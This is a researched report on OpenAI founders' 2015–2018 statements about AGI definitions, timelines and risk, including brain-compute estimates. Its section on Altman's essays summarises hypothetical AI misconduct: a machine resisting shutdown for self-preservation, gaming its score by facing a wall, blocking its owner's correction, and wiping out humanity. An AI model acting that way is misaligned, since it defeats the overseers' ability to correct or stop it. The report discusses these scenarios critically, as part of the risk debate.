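# What OpenAI's founders said about the arrival and danger of AGI, 2015 to 2018

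## The founders, their terms and the debate they joined

OpenAI is the artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. A group of technology entrepreneurs and machine-learning researchers launched it as a nonprofit laboratory on December 11, 2015, with $1 billion in pledges (OpenAI, 2015). The founders had in mind an AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person can, which nobody knew how to build. Between early 2015 and late 2018, they discussed such machines in essays, interviews, talks and official documents. Some of them warned that the machines could wipe out humanity. The founders were much vaguer about when the machines might arrive, and they used several different terms for them.

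### Who the speakers were

Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches start-ups, from 2014 to 2019, according to the biography under his post *YC Changes*. He co-chaired OpenAI with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and became its chief executive only in March 2019, when it set up a profit-making arm (OpenAI, 2019). The change may have been small. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told TechCrunch that little had shifted internally, and that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever led technology and research while Altman helped with the rest of the management.

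Musk left the board in February 2018 and no longer spoke as an officer of OpenAI after that. OpenAI (2018) said that Tesla's growing work on AI could create a conflict of interest for him. OpenAI (2024) later said that Musk had demanded majority ownership and full control of a planned for-profit company and had left when the others refused. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Musk when it published the later account, and it chose which emails to include.

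Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and he took the same post at OpenAI. He was new to AI, and in *My path to OpenAI* he recalled teaching himself deep learning in 2015 and asking Altman that June what the planned laboratory was for. Altman answered that it was "to build safe human-level AI". Some weeks later Altman set up a dinner in Menlo Park for Brockman, Musk, Sutskever and a few others. The guests discussed how far off human-level AI seemed to be, but Brockman did not record what anyone answered.

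Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher at Google, became OpenAI's research director and later its chief scientist. Andrej Karpathy was a founding member and later ran AI at Tesla, according to his own biography. He has since joined Anthropic, a rival laboratory (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026).

Dario Amodei was not strictly a founder, since OpenAI did not list him in its announcement, but he was at the Menlo Park dinner and read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts on machine intelligence, for which Altman thanked him "especially". He joined OpenAI in August 2016 from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and OpenAI's *Team update August* introduced him alongside Clark. He became vice president of research and later co-founded Anthropic, which he runs, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*.

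### What would count as arrival

The founders used several names for the thing they expected. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) wrote about superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), meaning machine intelligence that surpasses human intelligence, but he set no test for it. In the founding announcement later that year, OpenAI used the term human-level AI for systems that reach "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) treated this as a new mission for the organisation. The vocabulary, at least, was new. In the mission statement it gave the US tax authorities for 2016, reprinted by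 the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence".

Even the definition of AGI kept changing. Less than a year after the Charter, Brockman and Sutskever replaced its phrase "highly autonomous" with "automated" in *The OpenAI Mission*. The new word could cover a machine that works under close human supervision.

These definitions set different standards. A system reaches human-level AI when it can match people at virtually all intellectual tasks. To count as AGI, systems have to outperform people in most economically valuable work, much of which is physical.

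A predicted date for AGI, human-level AI or superhuman AI cannot stand in for a date for either of the others. A company might build machines that drive trucks, pick fruit, keep accounts and answer customers' calls better than people do, without supervision. If those and similar jobs made up most of the economy's valuable work, the machines would be AGI under the Charter. But if they could not follow a research-level proof or write a readable novel, they would fall short of human-level AI by the 2015 standard, and it would be odd to call them superhuman. If these machines arrived in 2035 and a machine that could do the proofs and the novels arrived in 2060, a forecaster who had promised AGI by 2035 and a forecaster who had ruled out human-level AI before 2050 would both have been right.

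The choice of word matters less if AI passes from below human level to far above it within days or months (a "hard takeoff"), because it would then cross all the thresholds at nearly the same time. The likelihood of a hard takeoff was one of the main subjects of debate when Altman began writing.

### The debate of 2014 and 2015

The central book in the debate was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Altman recommended to his readers. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by a charity evaluator that Amodei advised, sets out the reasoning. Once machines can do most human jobs, the step to machines much more intelligent than people could be very quick. The result could be an extremely powerful agent whose goals do not fit human interests, and it could cause human extinction without any malice. In Bostrom's best-known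 illustration, an AI told to maximise a factory's output of paperclips converts the Earth into paperclips. It understands what its makers would have wanted but pursues the goal they gave it. GiveWell found the risk plausible enough to prepare for, but acknowledged weaknesses in the argument. Advanced AI might come first as tools that analyse and advise, with no goals to pursue in the world. Progress past human level might also be slow. Chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

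Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data in place of hand-written rules, made the argument feel less remote. Altman singled out two results: programs that write captions for photographs of complex scenes, and programs that beat people at video games using only the screen image and the controls. The machine-learning blog FastML was unimpressed by both. FastML's *What you wanted to know about AI* quotes a captioning system that described "a young boy" with "a baby in his mouth". Google reported that its game-playing program reached more than 75 percent of a professional player's level in over half of the 49 Atari titles, but FastML pointed out that it also fell short of 100 percent in over half. The program could not plan even a few seconds ahead in Ms. Pac-Man. The two readings are compatible, because a method can work across many tasks long before it performs well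 on them. FastML was measuring how good the programs were, while Altman was struck that a program could learn games it had never seen before.

Altman himself conceded that most people in the field thought SMI was many years off. Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and then moved to the Chinese search company Baidu, told Splinter in *The case against killer robots* that he saw no realistic path to it from current work. He compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In remarks reproduced in a forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, then added that he did not know. He was more worried about jobs, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or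 a distraction at a time when AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. MIT Technology Review's article on OpenAI's launch, *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, judged that even a toddler's intelligence would probably take much more than deep learning. But GiveWell cited surveys in which many researchers gave substantial odds to very capable machines arriving within 10 to 40 years.

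Karpathy had once been sceptical himself. In October 2012 he published a blog post whose title described AI as "really, really far away". It discussed a photograph in which President Obama sneaks a toe onto the scale while a colleague weighs himself, and Karpathy argued that a computer would have to know a great deal to understand the scene. Eversberg (2024) returned to the post in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*. Around two years after his post, Karpathy was publishing code for one of the captioning systems that FastML criticised, and a year after that he was at OpenAI.

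### Four questions for a timeline statement

In this report, a timeline statement is any public claim about when SMI, human-level AI or AGI will, might or will not arrive. These statements vary greatly in how much they commit the speaker to, and four questions reveal the differences.

1. What event does the speaker name? "AGI" in the Charter's sense is an event of a sort, though people could still quarrel over whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages. "Real intelligence" is not.
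2. What span of time does the speaker give? Altman thought SMI very likely "at some point". No passage of years can prove that wrong.
3. What probability does the speaker attach? "Could happen by 2030" is compatible with a 2 percent chance and with a 90 percent chance, and a listener would prepare very differently for each.
4. What condition does the forecast depend on? If the speaker assumes that computers will keep getting faster and they stop, the forecast has not failed. It no longer applies.

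This invented statement answers all four: "If the computing power that AI laboratories buy keeps doubling every year, there is a 40 percent chance that by the end of 2030 a single AI system will do the whole job of a tax accountant, unsupervised and with fewer errors than the median accountant." In 2031 anyone can look up what the laboratories bought and test the system on a stack of tax returns. One result would not settle whether 40 percent was the right number, since either outcome is compatible with it, but readers could learn a good deal about a person's judgment from twenty such forecasts.

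A forecast such as "Thinking machines are on their way, and people will be surprised how soon" answers none of these questions, so the forecaster can claim success in any year, after any invention.

In its founding announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. That is a statement about timelines even though it gives no date or probability, and it may have been the most defensible one anyone could make in 2015.

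### Why the kind of text matters

People express the same belief differently depending on their audience and who checks their words. Altman published his essays on his own blog. Friends read the drafts, but he had no editor, so the essays are probably the closest thing in the public record to what he thought. In an interview, a journalist picks the questions, and an editor picks which answers to keep and can easily cut a hedge.

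The founding announcement was partly a recruiting document. Brockman's account of the Menlo Park dinner makes clear that the plan depended on hiring the best AI researchers in the world, and many leading researchers found talk of superintelligence silly. OpenAI therefore had good reason to sound ambitious without naming a year for AGI's arrival. The announcement's wording has also changed since its release. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted it that day, and in that copy OpenAI wants AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's own site now ends at "as possible", without the word "safely".

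Testimony to a legislature has a stricter check. Clark (2018) was answerable for the facts in his written statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, because knowingly misleading Congress is a crime, but that threat does little to constrain sincere guesses about the future. A data analysis can be checked most thoroughly, since anyone with the figures can redo the calculations, although the results may support weaker conclusions about AGI than the author would like.

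The private emails that OpenAI released in 2024 include details that its public texts left out. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected the algorithm to take another two to four years of experiments, which puts the earliest arrival around 2023 to 2025. His estimate also depended on deep learning hardware getting ten times faster each year. This is far more specific than anything in the founding announcement or in the Charter, where OpenAI wrote nine months later only that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain". But the email was also a pitch to a funder, in which Sutskever asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He also predicted in it that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years,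 which it was not.

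## Altman's essays on machine intelligence, 2015 to 2017

Altman published the first of two blog posts on machine intelligence on February 25, 2015, more than nine months before OpenAI was founded. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he explained why people should fear superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), and he promised the second part for the next day. It came out the following week, and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered it as that week's news on March 6. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* Altman set out what governments should do about the threat. He had planned to write only this part, but after showing drafts to a few people he realised that he had to explain the fear first.

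Altman set no test for SMI, so VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* supplied its own description of machines that "can get smarter on their own" and have more computing power than humans "in many capacities". Many computers that already existed would have met the second condition.

### How indifferent machines could kill everyone

Altman opened by calling superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other catastrophes were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. He ranked SMI first because it could kill everyone, whereas a virus would probably leave survivors. He did not estimate the probability that SMI would kill everyone.

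Altman argued that a machine could endanger people without any hostility toward them, while pursuing some other goal. Most goals, on reflection, could use resources that people are using now, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do because we don't want bacteria in our way, not because we bear them ill will.

Altman wrote that some goals, such as self-preservation, would be easier to achieve with no people at all. A machine cannot finish its work once somebody has switched it off, so a machine with almost any goal has some reason to stop people from switching it off. He expected that someone would eventually give a program the "fitness function", or score to raise, of "survive and reproduce". Even if nobody did, he thought surviving and reproducing would probably be useful steps towards many other goals.

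Choosing a harmless fitness function does not remove the problem, because programs often meet their fitness functions in ways that nobody predicted, as Altman had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab. A cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt could get full marks by facing the wall. Its owner could fix this by rewriting the scoring, but a machine that was cleverer than its owner and had a reason to protect its score might prevent the change.

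Altman granted that if fitter machines replaced humans, evolution would in some sense be working as designed. As a human, he wanted to fight this, though he was not sure that anyone could win. He also suggested that extinction might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. Perhaps biological intelligence always builds machine intelligence, which then wipes it out. But astronomers should then see the machines, and Altman could suggest only that the machines hide "for some reason".

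These arguments give decent grounds for expecting conflict between people and a machine with the wrong goal, but not for expecting extinction. People have washed their hands for centuries, and bacteria still thrive, even on hands. For indifference to kill everyone, the machine's goal would have to require most of the planet, and the machine would have to be too powerful for people to defend themselves. Altman assumed both. GiveWell's point about tools gives some reason to doubt the first assumption, since a program that answers a question and then stops has little use for farmland. Reproduction is also a less certain subgoal than survival, because a machine that copied itself might create its own competitors.

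### What he wanted governments to do

Altman generally thought technology was over-regulated, but in part 2 he asked the US and all other governments to regulate the development of SMI. He made five proposals. Governments should look for groups that are training an SMI or getting help from one, and companies should periodically show regulators what their systems can do, without revealing how. Past a certain point, developers should work under safeguards, such as computers with no network connection, outside code reviews and a person approving each round of self-improvement. The first SMI should have built-in rules to do no direct or indirect harm to humanity, to detect other SMI under development without taking further action, and otherwise to have no effect on the world. Groups that comply should get generous research funding, especially for safety work. Finally, there should be a longer-term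 framework for living alongside SMI. The most optimistic version he could see was some kind of merger between humans and machines.

Altman admitted that the list was not nearly specific enough, and he expected the safeguards to stop only accidents. A machine that obeyed the built-in rules could not cure a disease or advise a doctor, so no company would have a commercial reason to build it. If it found a reckless rival, it could only report it. Altman conceded that nobody knew how to implement such rules.

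Altman's proposals did not depend on when SMI would arrive. He wanted safety research to start at once because there was a huge amount to do and ordinary AI work contributed almost nothing to it. That reasoning is much the same whether SMI is 20 years off or 80, which may be partly why he was so loose about the timing.

### What he said about when

Across the two posts Altman used at least eight phrases about timing. Some of them report what other people thought.

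| Phrase | Post | Whose view, and of what |
|---|---|---|
| "many, many years away" | Part 1 | Most people working in the field, as Altman perceived them |
| "very likely" to happen "at some point" | Part 1 | Altman's own, with no limit on the wait |
| "probably still somewhat far away" | Part 1 | Altman's own, especially for a machine that builds killer robots with no human help |
| "ten or one hundred years away" | Part 1 | Altman's own: the span over which he found it difficult to have strong opinions |
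| "somewhere crazy" in 40 years, so around 2055 | Part 1 | Altman's own, without saying that the crazy place includes SMI |
| "never going to happen or definitely very far off" | Part 1 | Other people's, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking" |
| "probably still decades away" | Part 2 | Altman's own |
| "at some point in the next century" | Part 2 | Altman's own, about the greatest injection of randomness the world has ever seen |

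Altman's statements do not contradict one another. He had disclaimed only strong opinions, and "probably still decades away" is a weak one. The people he called sloppy were certain that SMI was far off, while he thought it only likely. By "the next century" he presumably meant the next hundred years, although the phrase could also mean the 2100s.

The statements are compatible mostly because they are loose. Suppose that in March 2015 two people both gave SMI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2115, but one gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and the other gave it 2 percent. Both could have agreed with every sentence of Altman's own in the table. Yet the first would have wanted a crash programme in AI safety, while the second might have been content to fund a few PhD students.

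Altman's 40-year comparison is less concrete than it looks. He wrote that 40 years earlier the world had Pong, a video game in which two paddles bat a dot across a screen. By 2015 it had computers that beat people at most games, and virtual reality that he generously described as hard to tell from the real thing. He asked readers to imagine as much change again over the next 40 years. But he undercut most of this comparison by conceding that the previous 40 years had brought little progress on the parts that seem really hard, such as learning and creativity. If the trend on those parts had been nearly flat, extending it to 2055 would give little reason to expect SMI.

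Altman later gave much shorter estimates. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Three thousand days from then is December 2032. By June 2026 he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. If he is right, this will happen about 15 years after his first essay, and "decades" was too cautious an estimate.

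### Why he would not name a year

Altman gave several reasons for thinking that nobody could know how close SMI was. One, in part 1, was that progress in machine intelligence is "a double exponential function". He wrote that human-written programs and computing power were both improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would also improve exponentially.

An exponential quantity grows by the same factor in every period, as in 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. In a double exponential the factor also grows, as in 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Two exponential trends combined produce another ordinary exponential, not a double one. If programs become twice as efficient every two years and computers become twice as fast every two years, the combined gain after t years is 2^(t/2) × 2^(t/2) = 2^t, which doubles every year. After ten years the combined gain is about a thousandfold, against 32-fold for either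 trend alone.

A real double exponential requires one growing quantity to set the growth rate of another. If hardware H grows as e^(ht), and software S improves at a percentage rate proportional to H, then dS/dt = cHS. The solution is S = S₀ exp[(c/h)(e^(ht) − 1)], which has an exponential in its exponent. Something like this could happen if programs did the research on better programs and ran on ever faster machines. It would not happen if each improvement were harder to find than the last, because the extra computing power might then only keep progress at its old rate. With his formula, Altman therefore assumed that self-improvement already works and does not run into diminishing returns, which was the point people disagreed about. He did hedge his conclusion, writing that progress might "go vertical" or might be so gradual that we barely notice.

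His claim about hardware was easier to check, and it was only partly right. TOP500 is a project that ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year. TOP500's *Highlights* (2015) reported that the speed of the slowest machine on the list grew 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008, but only 55 percent a year after that. Both rates are exponential, but over ten years the old one multiplies speed by about 610 and the new one by about 80. The Chinese machine Tianhe-2 ranked first in June 2013 at 33.86 petaflop/s, or 33.86 × 10^15 operations a second (TOP500 (2013)), and still ranked first at the same speed in June 2015. These figures cover only supercomputers, and the hardware that AI laboratories used followed a different trend, which OpenAI measured in 2018.

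Altman also suggested that a single algorithm might be missing. His undergraduate adviser had told him that brain research made this seem possible, and he said that many respected researchers on the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, believed one algorithm lay behind all intelligence. He concluded, "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away." This supports a wide range of dates rather than an early one, since a single missing idea can take a week or a century to find. Altman later decided that the algorithm had been found. Lockwood, in *The Intelligence Age*, quotes his 2024 claim that "humanity discovered an algorithm" able to learn any distribution of data, and his summary that deep learning worked and got better with scale. Deep learning already existed in 2015, so on this account the main thing missing then was computing power. But by 2024 Altman was running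 a company that had bet on scaling up deep learning, which gives him a reason to remember it that way.

A related reason was emergence, in which a whole system does things that none of its parts can do. Creativity might emerge from a few simple algorithms running on enough computing power, in which case the lack of creative machines in 2015 would not prove that they were far away. Altman noted that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but produce wildly different abilities. The comparison supports his argument less than he implied, because a human brain is about three times the size, and that much "more of the same" is not a small difference. The larger problem is that emergence can be used to excuse any lack of progress. If machines show no sign of creativity either a year before the breakthrough or when the whole approach is a dead end, an observer cannot tell the two situations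 apart.

Finally, Altman complained that people redefine intelligence whenever a program gets good at something. Chess, the quiz show Jeopardy and driving all seemed to need intelligence until machines managed them. He has a point, but people may also have learned from the chess programs that chess does not need general intelligence. Altman had drawn that lesson himself in an earlier blog post, which a commenter quotes in bjornroberg's discussion thread *AI (2014)*. He dropped chess as an example because computers play it "with no intuition or instinct" and merely search a great many moves. In part 1, he also credited the progress in games to "basic search with a lot of compute power".

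Together, his reasons support his complaint about people who were sure that SMI was far off, but they count equally against anyone who was sure it was near. Altman used them only against the first group, and he went further in his next post. *Technology predictions* is a list of famous forecasting blunders, such as Wilbur Wright's admission that in 1901 he expected no human flight for fifty years. The last entry is "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", which Altman attributed to many otherwise smart people in 2015, although nothing had yet refuted it. The entry just above it is a failure of the opposite kind, the prediction that Bitcoin would definitely trade at $10,000 or more by the end of 2014.

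### A recipe for guessing the date

Altman came closest to giving a method for predicting the date in a footnote to "probably still decades away". He said that readers who wanted to guess a date should think about computing power and algorithms. For computing power, they should assume a brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), with the average neuron firing five times a second, and then ask when a machine would have enough memory and speed to simulate that.

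Altman's figures of 10^14 synapses and five firings a second imply that the brain handles 5 × 10^14 synaptic events a second, because a neuron signals all its synapses each time it fires. He did not do this calculation himself. The introductory text *Neural Networks* uses the same familiar method. It assumes ten firings a second and one operation per event, and gets about 10^15 operations a second.

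The recipe leaves out how many arithmetic operations a computer needs to imitate one event. If each event takes one operation, simulating a brain requires 5 × 10^14 operations a second, or half a petaflop/s. Tianhe-2, the fastest computer in the world throughout 2015, ran at 33.86 petaflop/s on a standard test, according to TOP500's *June 2015* (2015). That is 68 times the requirement. At least a hundred machines were fast enough, since the hundredth on the list ran at 0.7 petaflop/s. A set of 81 Titan X graphics cards would also be fast enough, at the speed that *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives for one card.

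At 100 operations per event, the requirement rises to 50 petaflop/s. Tianhe-2 falls about a third short of that, though its theoretical peak of 54.9 petaflop/s would just have been enough.

The number of operations could be far higher if individual neurons perform complex computations. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) starts from the same kind of multiplication and gets 10^9 operations a second for a fruit fly. Including the computation inside each neuron raises that estimate more than a millionfold, to 1.2 × 10^15. The same factor would raise Altman's estimate for the human brain to 6 × 10^20. The table converts these assumptions into dates using the 55 percent annual growth that TOP500 reported.

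| Operations per event | Speed needed (operations a second) | Tianhe-2's speed as a share of this | Date on the 2015 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^14 | 68 times enough | June 2013 at the latest |
| 100 | 5 × 10^16 | about two thirds | 2016 |
| 1.2 million | 6 × 10^20 | about 1/18,000 | around 2037 |

Comparing memory gives a similar result. Tianhe-2 had 1,375 tebibytes, or about 1.5 × 10^15 bytes, according to TOP500's *No.1 from Jun 2013 until Nov 2015*. That is 15 bytes for each synapse Altman assumed. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) estimates that describing a synapse takes around 6 bytes, including 20 bits to record which neuron it comes from, so a description of all those synapses would have fitted in Tianhe-2's memory. But the paper assumes ten times as many synapses as Altman did, which brings the total to six petabytes, four times Tianhe-2's memory. The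 brain modeller Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store his simulation's synaptic strengths and had to regenerate its anatomy at every step, as Carlsmith (2020) recounts in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*.

Carlsmith wrote that report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and it is the most thorough attempt at the question. He consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he assumed only 0.1 to 1 firings a second, well below Altman's five, and allowed 1 to 100 operations per event. The project grew out of arguments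 by Amodei, who had read Altman's drafts.

Later writers have not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the estimates in the literature between 10^15 and 10^17, depending on what people count. Counting signals that cross synapses gives the low figure, and including slower chemical changes and the processing in a neuron's branches raises it. The sceptical paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives Carlsmith's range as 10^15 to 10^21, which leaves out the lower half of the figures he found most plausible.

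Tianhe-2 was 34 times as fast as Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain and about a third as fast as the top of his plausible range. So on most reasonable assumptions, the world's fastest computer in early 2015 had enough raw speed or was close to having it. Altman's "decades" therefore cannot have come from the hardware half of his recipe, unless he thought each event took many thousands of operations. He may have been thinking of computers that an ordinary laboratory could afford, though he asked only when "a machine" would be able to do it. OpenAI itself had not built the equivalent of a human brain in 2017, even though its 600 graphics processors were fast enough for seven, assuming that each matched a Titan X and that each event took one operation.

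The rest of the wait must come from the software, and the recipe mixes up two projects: copying a brain and building intelligence by another route. Copying a brain requires its wiring diagram as well as a fast computer, and nobody had a diagram of a human brain. Even a very large simulation such as Izhikevich's therefore could not be a copy of any particular person's brain. The 2018 paper on insect brains mentions a far smaller project, in which a purpose-built machine emulated a patch of cortex with 300 million synapses, about 1/300,000 of Altman's total. Building intelligence by another route requires a learning algorithm and the computation to train it. Carlsmith stresses that training takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image classifier he cites used about 10^10 operations to label a picture and 10^19 to train.

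Suppose that a simulated brain had to learn for 20 years of its own time, as a person does. By a rough calculation, this would take about 3 × 10^23 operations at one operation per event, which Tianhe-2 could have done in 108 days. At 100 operations per event, Tianhe-2 would have needed almost 30 years. Today's learning programs need much more experience than people do. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself in training. Researchers also have to run many failed experiments before they find an algorithm that works.

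Altman gave no numbers when he wrote about algorithms. Captioning and the game-playing programs impressed him, but he thought programs were weaker at unsupervised learning, which means finding patterns in data that nobody has labelled. He considered this probably a critical part of human intelligence. Researchers he had spoken to were optimistic about it, and he had no reason to think it was "outside the scope of a Turing machine", the mathematical model of what any computer can compute. If so, some program could do it, but the arrival date depended almost entirely on how long people would take to write that program.

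### *The Merge*

Altman returned to the subject in December 2017, two years after he helped found OpenAI, in *The Merge*, which the publishing site Medium had invited him to write. It is the only one of the three essays that mentions calendar years. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to talk about the year humans and machines would merge, and that "most guesses seem to be between 2025 and 2075."

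The range comes from other people's guesses about when humans and machines will merge or, failing that, when "rapidly improving AI or a genetically enhanced species" will surpass humans. Altman did not say whose guesses they were, how many he had heard or whether he agreed. A guess of 2060 would be correct if genetically enhanced people surpassed today's humans that year, even if AI had made no progress since 2017. The range is therefore not a forecast for AGI by Altman or OpenAI.

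Altman thought the merger would be gradual rather than arrive in a single year. He thought it had already begun, because phones directed what people did and when, and social media feeds determined how they felt. It could later take many forms; people might plug electrodes into their brains, or "just become really close friends with a chatbot". This definition is so broad that no one could show the merger had failed to happen.

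In 2015 Altman thought superhuman AI was very likely to arrive at some point. In 2017 he was more definite, writing that it "is going to happen" unless we destroy ourselves first. His reason was that science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. On timing he said only that the merge would probably come "sooner than most people think". If he meant most of his Silicon Valley acquaintances, that suggests a date before about 2050, the middle of their range, but it hardly restricts the date if he meant the general public, who may never have thought about it.

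In 2015 Altman had warned that machine intelligence might kill people because they were in the way. In 2017 he described humans and machines as two species that would come into conflict because both wanted to be dominant, and he thought a merger was probably the best that humans could hope for. Otherwise, he wrote, we might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and is then no longer needed. The Nation (2026) fairly cites the essay as evidence that Altman did not expect humanity to exist in its present form for long. This time he proposed no regulation. He wrote that the process probably could not be stopped, and asked the world to take it more seriously because worldwide coordination is slow.

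Altman again called progress double exponential, this time because hardware and the number of smart people working on AI were both growing exponentially. The earlier objection still applies, because the product of two exponentials is an ordinary exponential unless extra researchers raise the rate of progress itself. But he offered new evidence, writing that the most surprising thing he had learned at OpenAI was how closely AI breakthroughs tracked increases in computing power. His 2015 footnote had treated hardware and algorithms as separate problems, with a trend line for hardware but only researchers' optimism for algorithms. If breakthroughs do follow computing power, growth in hardware is also evidence about progress in algorithms.

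## OpenAI's official documents, 2015 to 2018

Altman wrote in March 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away". He helped launch OpenAI nine months later, but the announcement did not include this estimate or any other. OpenAI also gave no date for human-level AI or AGI in its technical goals of June 2016 or its Charter of April 2018. The announcement explained why OpenAI thought dates were hard to guess, and the Charter mentioned a period of two years, which readers can easily mistake for a forecast.

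### Surprises in both directions

Brockman and Sutskever signed the founding announcement together with "the OpenAI team". In the announcement's only sentence directly about timing, OpenAI wrote that AI's "surprising history" made it "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach".

Chess was one disappointment in that history. Researchers once thought that a program able to play chess well would lead them to the algorithms behind human-level intelligence. But the programs they built worked by searching through a huge number of moves, a method that is little help in writing a letter or folding a shirt. Anyone who had treated chess as the last step before human-level AI would have expected it soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

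Deep learning, by contrast, did better than people expected. Researchers had explored it for decades with modest success before it began to produce the best results in recognising objects, translating languages and transcribing speech. OpenAI said it worked on such varied problems because its structures can "twist" themselves into many different algorithms, depending on the data.

A forecaster who learns this history should become less certain about when human-level AI will arrive, without shifting her overall estimate earlier or later. If in 2015 she gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2090, she might raise the first figure to 20 percent and lower the last to 80, but she would have no reason to change the middle one. The change matters in practice because she would now think it twice as likely that people have at most ten years to prepare.

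A version of Wikipedia's *OpenAI* from about late 2018 similarly introduced the timing sentence with the claim that safety research cannot safely wait. OpenAI had used the sentence to make a slightly different argument, that by the time human-level AI came within reach, there should be a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

Two episodes are weak evidence that a whole field is unpredictable. A field can be surprising in its details but fairly regular overall, just as insurers can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. By December 2017 Altman thought AI breakthroughs had closely tracked increases in computing power. If he was right, the history was less surprising than it had seemed to OpenAI in 2015, and forecasters could have learned something from chip prices.

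The text around the timing sentence suggests that the founders expected to have some time. OpenAI described current systems as "impressive but narrow" and expected researchers to "keep whittling away at their constraints", which sounds like slow work. It wrote about what would matter "when" human-level AI came within reach, not if. It hoped to grow into the leading institution it was calling for, although it had only nine founding researchers and engineers, counting Brockman and Sutskever. That plan is reasonable if human-level AI is 10 or 50 years away, but makes little sense if it is two years away.

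### A milder account of the danger

Less than ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that the possible benefits of human-level AI were difficult to grasp, and that the same was true of the harm it might do "if built or used incorrectly".

The two statements are technically compatible, since extinction would damage society, but a reader who had never seen Altman's essay could take OpenAI's sentence to be about unemployment or surveillance. OpenAI also paired the danger with an equally large benefit, while Altman's first essay was almost entirely about the threat. OpenAI's announcement did not explain how the damage would happen. "Built incorrectly" is broad enough to cover Altman's machine with a badly chosen goal, but nothing in the announcement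 would lead a newcomer to imagine one. "Used incorrectly" adds a different problem, people who do harm with a machine that works as intended. Altman had asked governments to regulate in March, but in December OpenAI proposed a nonprofit laboratory and did not mention regulation.

Journalists added the alarm that was missing from OpenAI's announcement. BBC's *Tech giants pledge $1bn for 'altruistic AI' venture, OpenAI* cited Musk's description of AI as humanity's "biggest existential threat" and Stephen Hawking's warning about machines that redesign themselves at an ever increasing rate before quoting the announcement's sentence about damage. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) mentioned killer robots of the "Terminator" type. The blogger Patrick Durusau, who posted a copy of the announcement that night, joked that with Musk as co-chair he had expected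 the name SkyNet.

The founders' emails about the draft, which came out in Musk's lawsuit, show that Brockman and Musk at first had different readers in mind. On November 22, 2015, Brockman told Musk that the message mostly had to appeal to the research community, or at least to the people they wanted to hire. He did not want to soften the message and said he would be comfortable with something stronger. Musk wanted a post for the general public, with a link to a longer one for recruits. By December 8, however, Musk was telling Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." He added that the opening summary was the part everyone would read and the press would mostly quote.

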